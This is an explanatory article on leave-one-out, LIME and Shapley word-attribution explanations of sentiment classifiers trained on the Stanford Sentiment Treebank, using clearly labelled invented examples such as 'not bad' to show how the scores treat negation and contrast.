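# Word-removal explanations of sentiment classifiers: what they show about negation, contrast and a lean toward positive predictions

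## What a sentiment classifier computes and what a word-level explanation is

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, such as a sentence from a film review, as positive or negative. Businesses use these programs on customer reviews, and researchers use them on social media posts. Most modern ones are neural networks with tens or hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular sentence was labelled positive. In one family of methods, researchers remove or mask some of the words, run the classifier again, and record how much the output changes. They treat these changes as scores for the words, and use the scores to argue about how the classifier handles negation and sentences that contrast a merit with a fault, and whether it leans toward positive predictions.

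### From text to log-odds

A sentiment classifier usually starts as a pretrained language model, a network already trained on a large body of unlabelled text. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained at Google on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. During pretraining, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and adjusted the network to predict them from the context on both sides. They replaced most of the chosen tokens with a special mask symbol. This symbol never appears in the labelled data used in the next stage of training. They acknowledge this mismatch, which is also relevant to explanations that mask a finished classifier's input.

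The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the developer adds a small output layer to the pretrained network, feeds in labelled examples, and adjusts all the parameters to make the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In the smaller of the two BERT models, the new layer has 1,536 weights (two labels times 768 numbers), compared with 110 million existing parameters. Three passes over the labelled data were enough for Devlin and colleagues, who report that fine-tuning takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips.

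*Behind the pipeline*, a lesson from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the public models, shows how a trained classifier processes the sentence "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life." The tokenizer splits the sentence into 16 tokens, including a marker at the start and one at the end; "I've" becomes three tokens and "HuggingFace" two. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The layers of the network then mix these vectors repeatedly, so that each vector comes to depend on the whole sentence. The output layer computes two scores from the vector at the opening marker, which for this sentence are −1.5607 for "negative" and 1.6123 for "positive".

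A function called softmax converts the two scores into probabilities. With s₊ for the positive score and s₋ for the negative one, it is

p(positive) = exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋)),

which gives 0.9598 in the example. The log-odds are the logarithm of p(positive) divided by p(negative), and with two labels they reduce to the plain difference s₊ − s₋, or 3.17. Zero means that the classifier is undecided, and a negative value means that it favours "negative". To get back from log-odds to a probability one computes 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)): log-odds of 1.4 are a probability of about 0.80, and log-odds of −1.4 a probability of about 0.20.

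The choice of scale affects how large a word's effect appears. Suppose a word adds 1.4 to the log-odds. In a sentence whose log-odds would otherwise be zero, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80. In the Hugging Face sentence, whose log-odds are already 3.17, it raises the probability only from 0.96 to 0.99. Measured in probability, the second effect is ten times smaller, even though the word changes the network's output scores equally in both sentences. Log-odds avoid this compression near probabilities of 0 and 1.

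### The film reviews behind the labels

Much of the research on these classifiers, and several of the most widely used classifiers, are based on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled text. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the treebank, which was built from 10,662 excerpts of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. An automatic parser split some of the excerpts, giving 11,855 sentences, and divided each sentence into nested phrases, from single words up to the whole sentence. Three paid online workers rated each of the 215,154 distinct phrases on a slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order and without context, so a worker who rated "slow and repetitive parts" could not know that the reviewer continued with "but".

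Socher and colleagues condensed the slider into five grades. SST-2, the two-class version, merges the two negative grades into one label and the two positive grades into another, and drops the neutral sentences. On the underlying scale from 0 to 1, scores below 0.4 are negative and scores above 0.6 are positive, according to the shared-task organisers' paper *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017). Dropping the neutral sentences removes about a fifth of the total and leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for development (the set on which researchers compare versions of a model) and 1,821 for the final test. It also leaves the classifier with no label for a lukewarm sentence, which complicates any claim that it favours one label.

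The name SST-2 refers to more than one training set, and papers do not always make clear which they mean. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) distinguishes a version with only the 6,920 sentences from one with all 98,794 non-neutral phrases; both use whole sentences for validation and testing. The version that made SST-2 a standard test has about 67,000 training items and is part of *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language tasks. Wang and colleagues write that they use only sentence-level labels, but this cannot be right for the training data. The treebank has far too few non-neutral sentences, so roughly nine in ten of the items must be phrases.

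The label balance depends on the version too. Potts (2022), one of the treebank's makers, gives counts in a teaching notebook, and *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning* (ValizadehAslani, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives them for the GLUE version.

| Data, neutral items left out | Positive | Negative | Share positive | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, whole sentences | 3,610 | 3,310 | 52.2% | Potts |
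| Training, sentences and phrases, duplicates removed | 42,672 | 34,944 | 55.0% | Potts |
| Training, GLUE version | 37,569 | 29,780 | 55.8% | ValizadehAslani and colleagues |
| Development, whole sentences | 444 | 428 | 50.9% | ValizadehAslani and colleagues |

The training data tilt slightly toward "positive", and the development data hardly tilt at all. A classifier that ignored its input and reproduced the GLUE training frequencies would give every text log-odds of 0.23.

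Training on phrases also changes what a classifier learns. *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (2019) compares BERT fine-tuned on the treebank's 8,544 training sentences with BERT fine-tuned on 155,019 labelled phrases, including neutral ones. Accuracy on the five grades rose only from 53.0% to 55.1%. On a separate collection of difficult sentences, the phrase-trained model did much better with negation and with words that strengthen or weaken a judgement, but worse with irony. Phrase training also gives a classifier many short inputs to learn from, but these are grammatical units, and a sentence with words removed from the middle usually is not.

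### Classifiers in common use

Devlin and colleagues report that BERT reached 93.5% accuracy on the SST-2 test sentences in its smaller size and 94.9% in its larger one. The classifier people are most likely to encounter is built on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Hugging Face's software library uses it by default when a programmer requests sentiment analysis without naming a model. Microsoft lists it in its model catalogue as *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, hosts a version as *distilbert-sst-2-int8*. According to its description page, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, the DistilBERT classifier is 91.3% accurate on the development set, compared with 92.7% for a comparable BERT. It therefore misclassifies about 76 of the 872 sentences.

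In 2026, fine-tuned classifiers of this kind suit high-volume work for which labelled examples exist. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found that BERT matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model prompted with instructions and a few examples, on SST-2 phrases. BERT cost about $8 per million requests and Claude about $600. Prompted models are the natural choice where labels are scarce or finer grades of sentiment matter. *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5, with no training data for the task, equalled the best fine-tuned classifiers at sorting Nepali text into three sentiment classes and beat them at sorting it into five.

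### Explanations that are faithful and explanations that look right

A local explanation explains one prediction on one input. For text, it is usually a score for each token, which software can display as a heat-map with different colours for words that pushed toward "positive" and toward "negative". The scores don't describe the classifier in general, and the same word may get a high score in one sentence and none in the next. One way to get the scores is ablation, which means removing part of the input. Its simplest form compares the output with and without a single token.

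Such a heat-map can look right even when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a human reader. The DistilBERT classifier shows how an explanation could be plausible but not faithful. Hugging Face warns that for sentences of the form "This film was filmed in" followed by a country, the model gives a positive probability of 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. Changing only the country name therefore lowers the log-odds from about 2.1 to −2.4. Most readers would expect the name to have no effect, so a heat-map that left it blank would seem sensible to them, even though it would hide the word that decided the prediction.

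Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse a persuasive explanation with a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but does not match the computation, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argue that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

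On their view, human opinion therefore cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could see that it matched the model would already understand the model. Researchers also cannot score explanations by how well they agree with the words people think should matter, since an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. For example, a heat-map that leaves "not" uncoloured may accurately show that a poor sentiment classifier ignores the word, even though the explanation itself looks poor.

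The explanation still has to be tested against the model. A common test erases the words with the highest scores and checks that the prediction changes, or erases those with the lowest scores and checks that it stays the same. This test is less independent when the scores themselves come from word removal, because any distortion that removal introduces affects both the scores and the check. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every test on every input, since an explanation is an approximation and will deviate from the model somewhere. They ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no verdict, and allow that a method might work well enough for film reviews and fail on question answering. Measuring faithfulness has not become much easier since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still treats it as an open problem,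 because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary with the task and the model.

### Why "not bad" and "slow but moving" are hard to score

Every heat-map relies on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. Negation is the clearest exception. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) gives the standard example that "bad" is a negative word but "not bad" is a positive phrase.

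If each word had one fixed score and the log-odds were the sum of the scores plus a constant, no score for "not" could make "bad" and "not good" negative while making "good" and "not bad" positive. The score would have to be above zero for "not" to turn "bad" positive, and below zero for it to turn "good" negative. A local explanation avoids this contradiction because it can give "not" a different score in each sentence. But the score then describes "not" together with some other word, and the heat-map doesn't show which one.

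In the treebank, negating a negative sentence tends to make it less negative without necessarily making it positive. Socher and colleagues point out that a film described as "not terrible" is less bad than a terrible one but may still not be good. SST-2 has no label for sentences that fall between negative and positive.

Contrast raises a different difficulty. In "slow but moving", both adjectives keep their ordinary sense, and "but" expresses no opinion of its own. It marks the part before it as a concession and the part after it as the main point. Socher and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence in which the reviewer concedes "slow and repetitive parts" and then, after "but", credits the film with enough spice to stay interesting. The sentence as a whole is positive. Reversing the short phrase to "moving but slow" keeps the same words but makes the verdict less favorable. A list with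 one fixed score for each word cannot represent this difference because it ignores word order.

When the scores for such a sentence look odd, the classifier may have failed to combine the words, or it may have combined them correctly and the explanation may have misleadingly divided their joint effect among them.

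## The view that removing one word shows what it contributes

A word's leave-one-out score is the model's output on the full text minus its output with that word removed. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) apply the idea to whole sentences and paragraphs in the prompts of large language models, and call it perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance. Google researchers Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) still treat this score as the target in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, and look only for ways to obtain it with less computation.

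### The case for removal

The score comes from an experiment in which someone changes the input in one place, leaves the classifier unchanged and records the difference in output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect this reasoning with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if an effect occurs in one situation but not in another that differs in a single respect, that respect is a cause of the effect or part of one. They identify 26 explanation methods that remove parts of the input. Leave-one-out is among the simplest, since it removes each part once and does no averaging or model-fitting afterwards.

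The experiment also needs only the model's predictions, which is why Harbecke's thesis *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) describes removal as a true black-box method. A customer who can only send text to a company's server can still compute the scores. Nothing in the procedure is random, so two people who remove words in the same way from the same text get the same numbers. Two networks that give the same output for every input also get identical scores even if they differ inside, which is not true of every method that uses a network's weights.

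Another argument for removal is that some better-known alternatives are weak. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods whose scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. These include SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's rate of change along a path from a blank input to the real one. They proved that for models as flexible as neural networks, someone who sees only these scores may do no better than random guessing at how the output responds when a feature changes. Two models can have the same scores and respond in opposite ways. One of their examples is a clinical-trial analysis in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on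 patients' survival.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, which can work better than more elaborate methods. A leave-one-out score directly measures how the output changes when one word is removed. But the theorem gives the view only limited support, because it deals with features that can take many values, such as a credit score, and not with words that are either present or absent. It also gives no reason to think that a leave-one-out score measures anything else.

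### From general classifiers to film reviews

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed the calculation in 2008 as a way to explain any classifier's predictions. It compares the prediction made with a feature to the prediction made without it. Most classifiers cannot run with a feature missing. For example, a medical model with an input for the patient's age needs a value there, so the researcher has to choose one. A text classifier, however, accepts inputs of different lengths, so the researcher can leave the word out.

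Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the approach to sentiment. They trained three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank to predict its five grades. A plain recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and updates a running summary, classified 45.3% of whole sentences correctly. An LSTM, which adds gates that control what the summary keeps, reached 50.1%, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions, reached 52.6%.

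For each word, Li and colleagues compared the network's loss before and after erasing it. The loss L is −log p(correct grade). It is zero when the network is certain of the right answer and grows as the probability of that answer falls. In the form that matches their published scores, the importance of a word is

(L without the word − L) / L,

averaged over the test examples that contain the word. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign.) A score of 9.5 means that the loss rose by 9.5 times its original size. On a single example the score cannot fall below −1, the value it takes when erasing the word removes the loss altogether.

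| Erased word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

The highest-ranked words were nearly all sentiment words, such as "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44) for the bidirectional LSTM. Li and colleagues conclude that this network is the most sensitive to such words, presumably because of its gates. Some of the difference between networks may come from the formula, which divides by the starting loss and so gives larger scores when a network is already confident. A word scores 9.5 if removing it lowers the probability of the correct grade from 0.99 to 0.90, but only 2.2 if removing it lowers that probability from 0.60 to 0.20.

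The negative scores were more useful for finding faults, because they mark words whose removal helps the network reach the correct grade. Li and colleagues sorted the worst cases into four patterns. Some sentiment words only describe the plot, like "shame" in a review of a film that "evokes shame". Others take on the opposite sense in context, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". A third group appears in ironic or unreal statements, such as "I should be enjoying this". The fourth group is words in the conceded half of a sentence or in a half that outweighs a concession. The most negative score, −0.90, went to "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by Michelle Williams", a sentence the human raters had marked as negative. Erasing the word removed 90% of the loss. Removal is most convincing here, because the score locates a specific mistake and anyone can confirm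 it by running the sentence again.

Li and colleagues also trained a second network to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes a classifier's label, with a reward that shrinks as the set grows. They tested it on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, in which guests rate rooms, service, value and location separately. The second network mostly chose phrases about the relevant aspect when the classifier had a memory component. Changing a bidirectional LSTM's label required erasing more words, sometimes including passages about something else.

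In a side experiment, they erased single components of pretrained word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, and found that component 31 dominated almost every task, from tagging parts of speech to recognising prefixes. When they removed it and retrained the networks, component 26 became dominant. Performance did not drop when they removed both and retrained the networks. A high erasure score therefore shows that a particular trained network relies on what was erased, but not that the task requires it.

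### The algorithm

For a text x with n tokens, the procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a target class, such as "positive", and an output f that measures the classifier's support for it, such as the log-odds.
2. Run the classifier on the full text and record f(x).
3. Remove token i and leave everything else in place.
4. Run the classifier again and record f(x without i).
5. Subtract, to get the score a_i = f(x) − f(x without i). Restore the token and repeat from step 3 for the next one.

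A positive score means that removing the token lowers the classifier's support for the target class. Explaining a prediction for an input of n tokens takes n + 1 runs. SST-2 examples have about 20 tokens (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021, *Double Trouble*), so each explanation takes about 21 runs of a small classifier.

The computation required becomes a problem only with long prompts and large models. Liu and colleagues obtained speed-ups of more than 300 times, partly by scoring whole paragraphs first and partly by using a small model in place of a large one. Liaw and colleagues proved that if a model responds smoothly enough as tokens fade out, the number of runs needed depends only on the acceptable error, not on the length of the text.

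### What to put in the gap

Step 3 doesn't specify how to remove a word. One option is to delete it, which shortens the text. The other common options keep the word's position and fill it with the mask symbol from pretraining, the symbol for out-of-vocabulary words, or a vector of zeros. Later papers cite Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's study both for deleting words and for replacing them with zeros.

Deleting a word moves every later word one position earlier. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) gives an example in which this shift disturbed the network's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on one token while processing another. Replacing the word with the unknown-word symbol disturbed the remaining weights less, so the paper recommends using that symbol.

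Researchers disagree most about the mask symbol. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) treats it as standard for text and holds that it removes a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim and colleagues, 2020) rejects it because the symbol never appears while the classifier is learning its task. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* notes that the network learned in pretraining to guess masked words, so it may restore some of the lost information from context, which would make the word's score too low.

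Considering how each model was trained resolves part of the disagreement. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask symbol for a model that learned to predict masked tokens at every position, so that a mask came to represent "no information" there. It argues that models which predict text from left to right have no such symbol and never learned to treat zeros or padding as the absence of information. A fine-tuned BERT falls in between by this standard, because it was trained with masks only in pretraining.

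Replacing a token with zeros also does not always remove its effect. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) found that some classifiers did not give an even output when every token was masked, because they average the vectors of all tokens, including the masked ones. The paper's remedy was to apply the mask a second time before averaging. Classifiers that use only the vector at the opening marker, as BERT's does, did not need this remedy.

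These choices change the scores considerably. For a thesis, Harbecke computed leave-one-out scores on the SST-2 development set with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, first by deleting each word and then by replacing it with the unknown-word symbol. Within a sentence, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that they differed only in scale. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the example of the negative fragment "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". With deletion, the largest score was a probability change of 1, so removing a single token switched the prediction from almost certainly negative to almost certainly positive. With the unknown-word symbol, the largest score was 0.35. The methods sometimes agree. For "good film, but very glum", both put almost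 all the weight on "good", with a score of 0.98.

It is hard to say which way of removing a word is best, because the usual tests also remove words. Pham and colleagues took a BERT classifier for SST-2, removed up to a fifth of the tokens in each text, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. On their scale, lower is better. When the test deleted words, scores from deletion did best (0.424), followed by those from the padding symbol (0.437) and the unknown-word symbol (0.446). When the test instead replaced words with ones predicted by BERT, padding did best (0.497) and deletion did worst (0.507). With replacements predicted by RoBERTa, deletion was best again. The differences are small and their order changes with the test, so there is little reason to prefer any of the three. Harbecke and Alt distrust them all because a classifier may react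 to the broken sentence rather than the missing word.

A heat map is therefore incomplete unless researchers state how they removed the words. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask researchers to report what they count as a feature's absence and what they compare the input with.

### Word pieces, scales and signs

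BERT's tokenizer often splits a word into pieces, so the pieces' scores have to be combined to score the whole word. *More Than Words* (2021) averages them, giving the example of "ailments", which is split into "ai", "lm" and "ents". *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum. If three pieces scored +1.5, −0.3 and 0, the word would get +0.4 with the average and +1.5 with the maximum. The maximum suits a search for supporting evidence, but it can hide a piece with a strongly negative score.

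Removing all the pieces of a word together avoids scoring them separately, which matters most for words with a negative prefix. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unfunny" into "un" and "funny". Removing "un" leaves a compliment, and removing "funny" leaves a fragment with little meaning. Both changes make the text less negative, so both pieces get negative scores. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) found that models generally combine such pieces well enough to recognise the negation. "Funny" could therefore get a negative score even when the classifier interprets "unfunny" correctly.

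The choice between probability and log-odds can reverse a comparison between two texts, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. In an invented glowing review, removing "brilliant" lowers the log-odds of "positive" from 8 to 5, and the probability from 0.9997 to 0.9933. In an invented lukewarm review, removing "quite" lowers the log-odds from 0.1 to −0.1, and the probability from 0.525 to 0.475. Removing "brilliant" therefore has fifteen times the effect of removing "quite" in log-odds (3.0 against 0.2), but about an eighth of the effect in probability (0.006 against 0.05). Within a single sentence, the words rank in the same order on both scales because every score starts from the same full text, but the gaps between the scores differ.

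Probability is still useful because it is closer to what a user sees. For example, a drop in log-odds from 8 to 5 will not change any decision. Papers that use log-odds do not always use the same unit. Pham and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which makes every score 1.44 times as large as it would be with natural logarithms.

The sign of a word's score depends on the target class. With two labels, a word that raises the probability of "positive" lowers the probability of "negative" by the same amount, so switching the target reverses the sign of every score. Harbecke and Alt think a good explanation should have this property, because a word that appears to support both labels does not explain the prediction. The raw scores from the output layer lack this property, since a word can raise both of them at once.

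Many programs measure each word's support for whichever label the classifier predicted. "Dreadful" then usually gets a positive score in a hostile review and a negative score in a favourable one, even if it pushes the classifier the same way in both. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky measured support for the correct label, which is why "masterpiece" and "dreadful" both came near the top of their list. Comparing scores across sentences requires measuring support for the same label every time, such as "positive".

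### Working through "not bad"

The two-word negation "not bad" shows what a leave-one-out score can and cannot support. The log-odds below are invented, for a hypothetical classifier that scores "bad" as negative, "not bad" as mildly positive, and empty text as slightly positive.

| Words left in the text | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | +0.4 | 0.60 |
| not | −0.6 | 0.35 |
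| bad | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| not bad | +1.4 | 0.80 |

With "positive" as the target, the leave-one-out scores are

- "not": 1.4 − (−2.6) = +4.0
- "bad": 1.4 − (−0.6) = +2.0

The score for "not" is easy to accept, because removing it leaves "bad", but the score for "bad" looks like an error, because a heat-map would colour the word as support for a positive prediction.

The score correctly describes the effect of removal. Deleting "bad" from this text lowers the log-odds by 2.0, because "not bad" is mild praise and a leftover "not" is slightly negative. Both versions of the text contain "not", so the score measures what "bad" adds to a text that already has a negation.

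Readers of a heat-map usually want to know instead how the classifier treats the word "bad". For that, Covert and colleagues describe the reverse calculation, which adds a single word to an empty text. It gives "bad" a score of −2.6 − 0.4 = −3.0 and "not" a score of −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0. These scores fit the ordinary meaning of "bad", but they explain the phrase no better, because both are negative while the classifier's prediction for the phrase is positive.

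The two leave-one-out scores also add up to 6.0, although the whole phrase raises the log-odds by only 1.0, from +0.4 to +1.4. Removing either word destroys the negation, so each word receives full credit for it. Harbecke and Alt do not consider this mismatch a defect, because forcing the scores to match the total can misrepresent words whose effects depend on each other. The mismatch may be slight for larger units such as sentences in a reference text, which are much more independent than "not" and "bad". Liu and colleagues found that when a language model answered questions from several paragraphs, the summed scores of a paragraph's sentences had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of removing the whole paragraph.

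A second invented classifier, which ignores "not" altogether, shows why it is risky to read the +2.0 as a fact about the word. Its log-odds are +0.4 for an empty text and for "not", and −2.6 for "bad" and for "not bad". Leave-one-out therefore gives "not" a score of 0 and "bad" a score of −3.0. "Bad" gets the colour that readers expect even though this classifier misreads the phrase, while the first classifier's heat-map looks strange because it reads the phrase correctly. A positive score for "bad" after "not" is therefore no evidence that a classifier mishandles negation. Scores can also be misleadingly small when two words each suffice for the verdict, since removing either one alone may then change almost nothing.

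## The view that a word's contribution must be averaged over many removals

Reviewers often praise a film twice in one sentence, and leave-one-out scores can then miss both pieces of praise. Suppose a classifier gives the following log-odds (again invented) for the two-word review "great, wonderful".

| Words left in the text | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.4 |
| great | 3.4 |
| wonderful | 3.4 |
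| great, wonderful | 3.6 |

Removing "great" lowers the log-odds only from 3.6 to 3.4, so its leave-one-out score is 0.2, and "wonderful" gets the same score. Together the two words raise the log-odds by 3.2, but their scores add up to only 0.4. A heat-map of these scores would show both words as almost colourless, even though the text's probability of being positive is 0.97.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, raised this objection against one-at-a-time removal, which Kononenko had helped to propose two years earlier. Their example is the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still known to be 1, so one-at-a-time removal wrongly treats both values as irrelevant. They instead examine every subset of the inputs. With both values hidden, the chance of a 1 is 3/4, and seeing the values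 raises it to 1. Each value gets half of the increase, or 1/8.

For "great, wonderful", averaging also requires measuring each word's effect when the other is absent. "Great" adds 3.0 to an empty text and 0.2 to a text that already contains "wonderful", so its average, called the Shapley value, is 1.6. "Wonderful" also gets 1.6, and the two scores sum to the 3.2 that the words add together. LIME, the other popular method that removes many words at once, gets its scores by fitting a linear model.

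### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as a way to explain any classifier by imitating it with a simple model in the neighbourhood of one input. Sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank were among their demonstrations. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the software does by default:

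1. List the d distinct words in the text.
2. Pick a random number between 1 and d, delete that many randomly chosen words, and delete every repeat of each. Do this 5,000 times.
3. Run the classifier on each shortened version and record the probability of the class of interest.
4. Give each version a weight that shrinks as the share t of deleted words grows: exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²). The constant ν, called the bandwidth, is 0.25.
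5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probability as a constant plus one coefficient for each word still present, with errors on heavily weighted versions counting for more.
6. Read the coefficients as the words' scores.

Each version with words removed is weighted by how close it is to the original. In a text of 20 different words, the weight is 0.98 with two words missing, 0.50 with ten missing, and 0.02 with 18 missing. The weight depends only on the number of deleted words, so deleting "not" lowers it as much as deleting "the". Some variants of the method fill the gaps with words that a language model proposes.

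Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows. They also proved that if a classifier just adds up a weight for each word, the coefficients approximately recover those weights, scaled by how prominent each word is in the text. No such guarantee covers neural networks. Mardaoui and Garreau also know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and the choice can change a coefficient's sign. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

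The two-word review shows why the bandwidth matters so much. If each of the four versions enters the fit once, with equal weight and log-odds as the output, both words get a coefficient of 1.6. With the default bandwidth, the full text has a weight of 1, the one-word versions 0.50 and the empty text 0.0003, and both coefficients drop to about 0.2. The fit then nearly ignores the empty text, the only version that shows how much either word changes the log-odds by itself, and LIME makes the same error as leave-one-out. The problem is milder in longer texts, because many versions that lack both words still have high weights.

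LIME's scores also don't have to add up to any particular total. In the equal-weight fit, the constant is 1.1, so the fitted line predicts 4.3 for the full review, but the classifier's output is 3.6.

### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. In a text explanation the players are words, and the earnings are the change in the classifier's output. Let N be the set of all n words and f(S) the output when the text shows only the words in S. The Shapley value of word i is

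φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i added) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, including the empty set. The second bracket is what word i adds to S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. One can therefore imagine revealing the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what word i adds at the moment it appears. Its position in the original sentence does not change. The leave-one-out score is one term of the sum, the case in which word i appears last, and it has a weight of 1/n.

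The output for a text with every word removed or masked is the base value, φ₀. In any single order, the additions lead from the base value to the output on the full text, so they must sum to the difference. Averaging over orders preserves this:

f(full text) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ.

For "great, wonderful", the sum is 0.4 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.6. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They define the base value slightly differently, as the prediction one would expect without knowing any of the features, which in practice is an average over background data. Software for text often uses the prediction for a single fully masked text instead, and the two values can differ.

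Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two further properties: a feature absent from the input scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model is changed so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every context. The proof settles whether to use Shapley values only for those who want scores that add up, as local accuracy requires. Harbecke and Alt, for example, do not. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about how little such scores can reveal also applies to Shapley values.

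Lundberg and Lee also support this view with human judgements. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise, and asked people to divide the credit for a score of 2. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values, which give each symptom +1, than with LIME or a third method. Leave-one-out would give each symptom −3, since removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the study shows that Shapley values are plausible but not that they are more faithful, because −3 correctly describes what removing a symptom does.

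### KernelSHAP

An exact Shapley calculation needs the output for every subset of words, or 2ⁿ runs. For a 20-word sentence that is 1,048,576, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP reduces the number by running the classifier on a sample of subsets and fitting a linear model, much as LIME does, but with other weights. A version that keeps k of the n words gets the weight

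(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, which forces the fitted line through both the base value and the real output. In a 20-word sentence, the weight is 0.05 for a version with one word or with 19, and about one millionth for a version with ten. LIME's weights fall steadily as words disappear, while these are highest at both ends.

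Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and all the subsets, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the two-word example, the constant must be 0.4 and the coefficients must total 3.2. The two words play the same role in the one-word versions, so each gets 1.6. With only a sample of the subsets, the coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values.

### "Not bad" again

For the invented classifier that classifies "not bad" correctly, the log-odds were +0.4 for an empty text, −0.6 for "not", −2.6 for "bad" and +1.4 for the full phrase. Each word's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Not" adds −1.0 if it comes first and +4.0 if it comes second, an average of +1.5. "Bad" adds −3.0 if it comes first and +2.0 if it comes second, an average of −0.5. Added to the empty-text value, the Shapley values must equal the log-odds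 for the full phrase, and they do, since 0.4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.4.

| Score | "not" | "bad" | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +4.0 | +2.0 | The word's effect when the other word is present |
| Word added to an empty text | −1.0 | −3.0 | The word's effect on its own |
| Shapley value | +1.5 | −0.5 | The average of those two effects |

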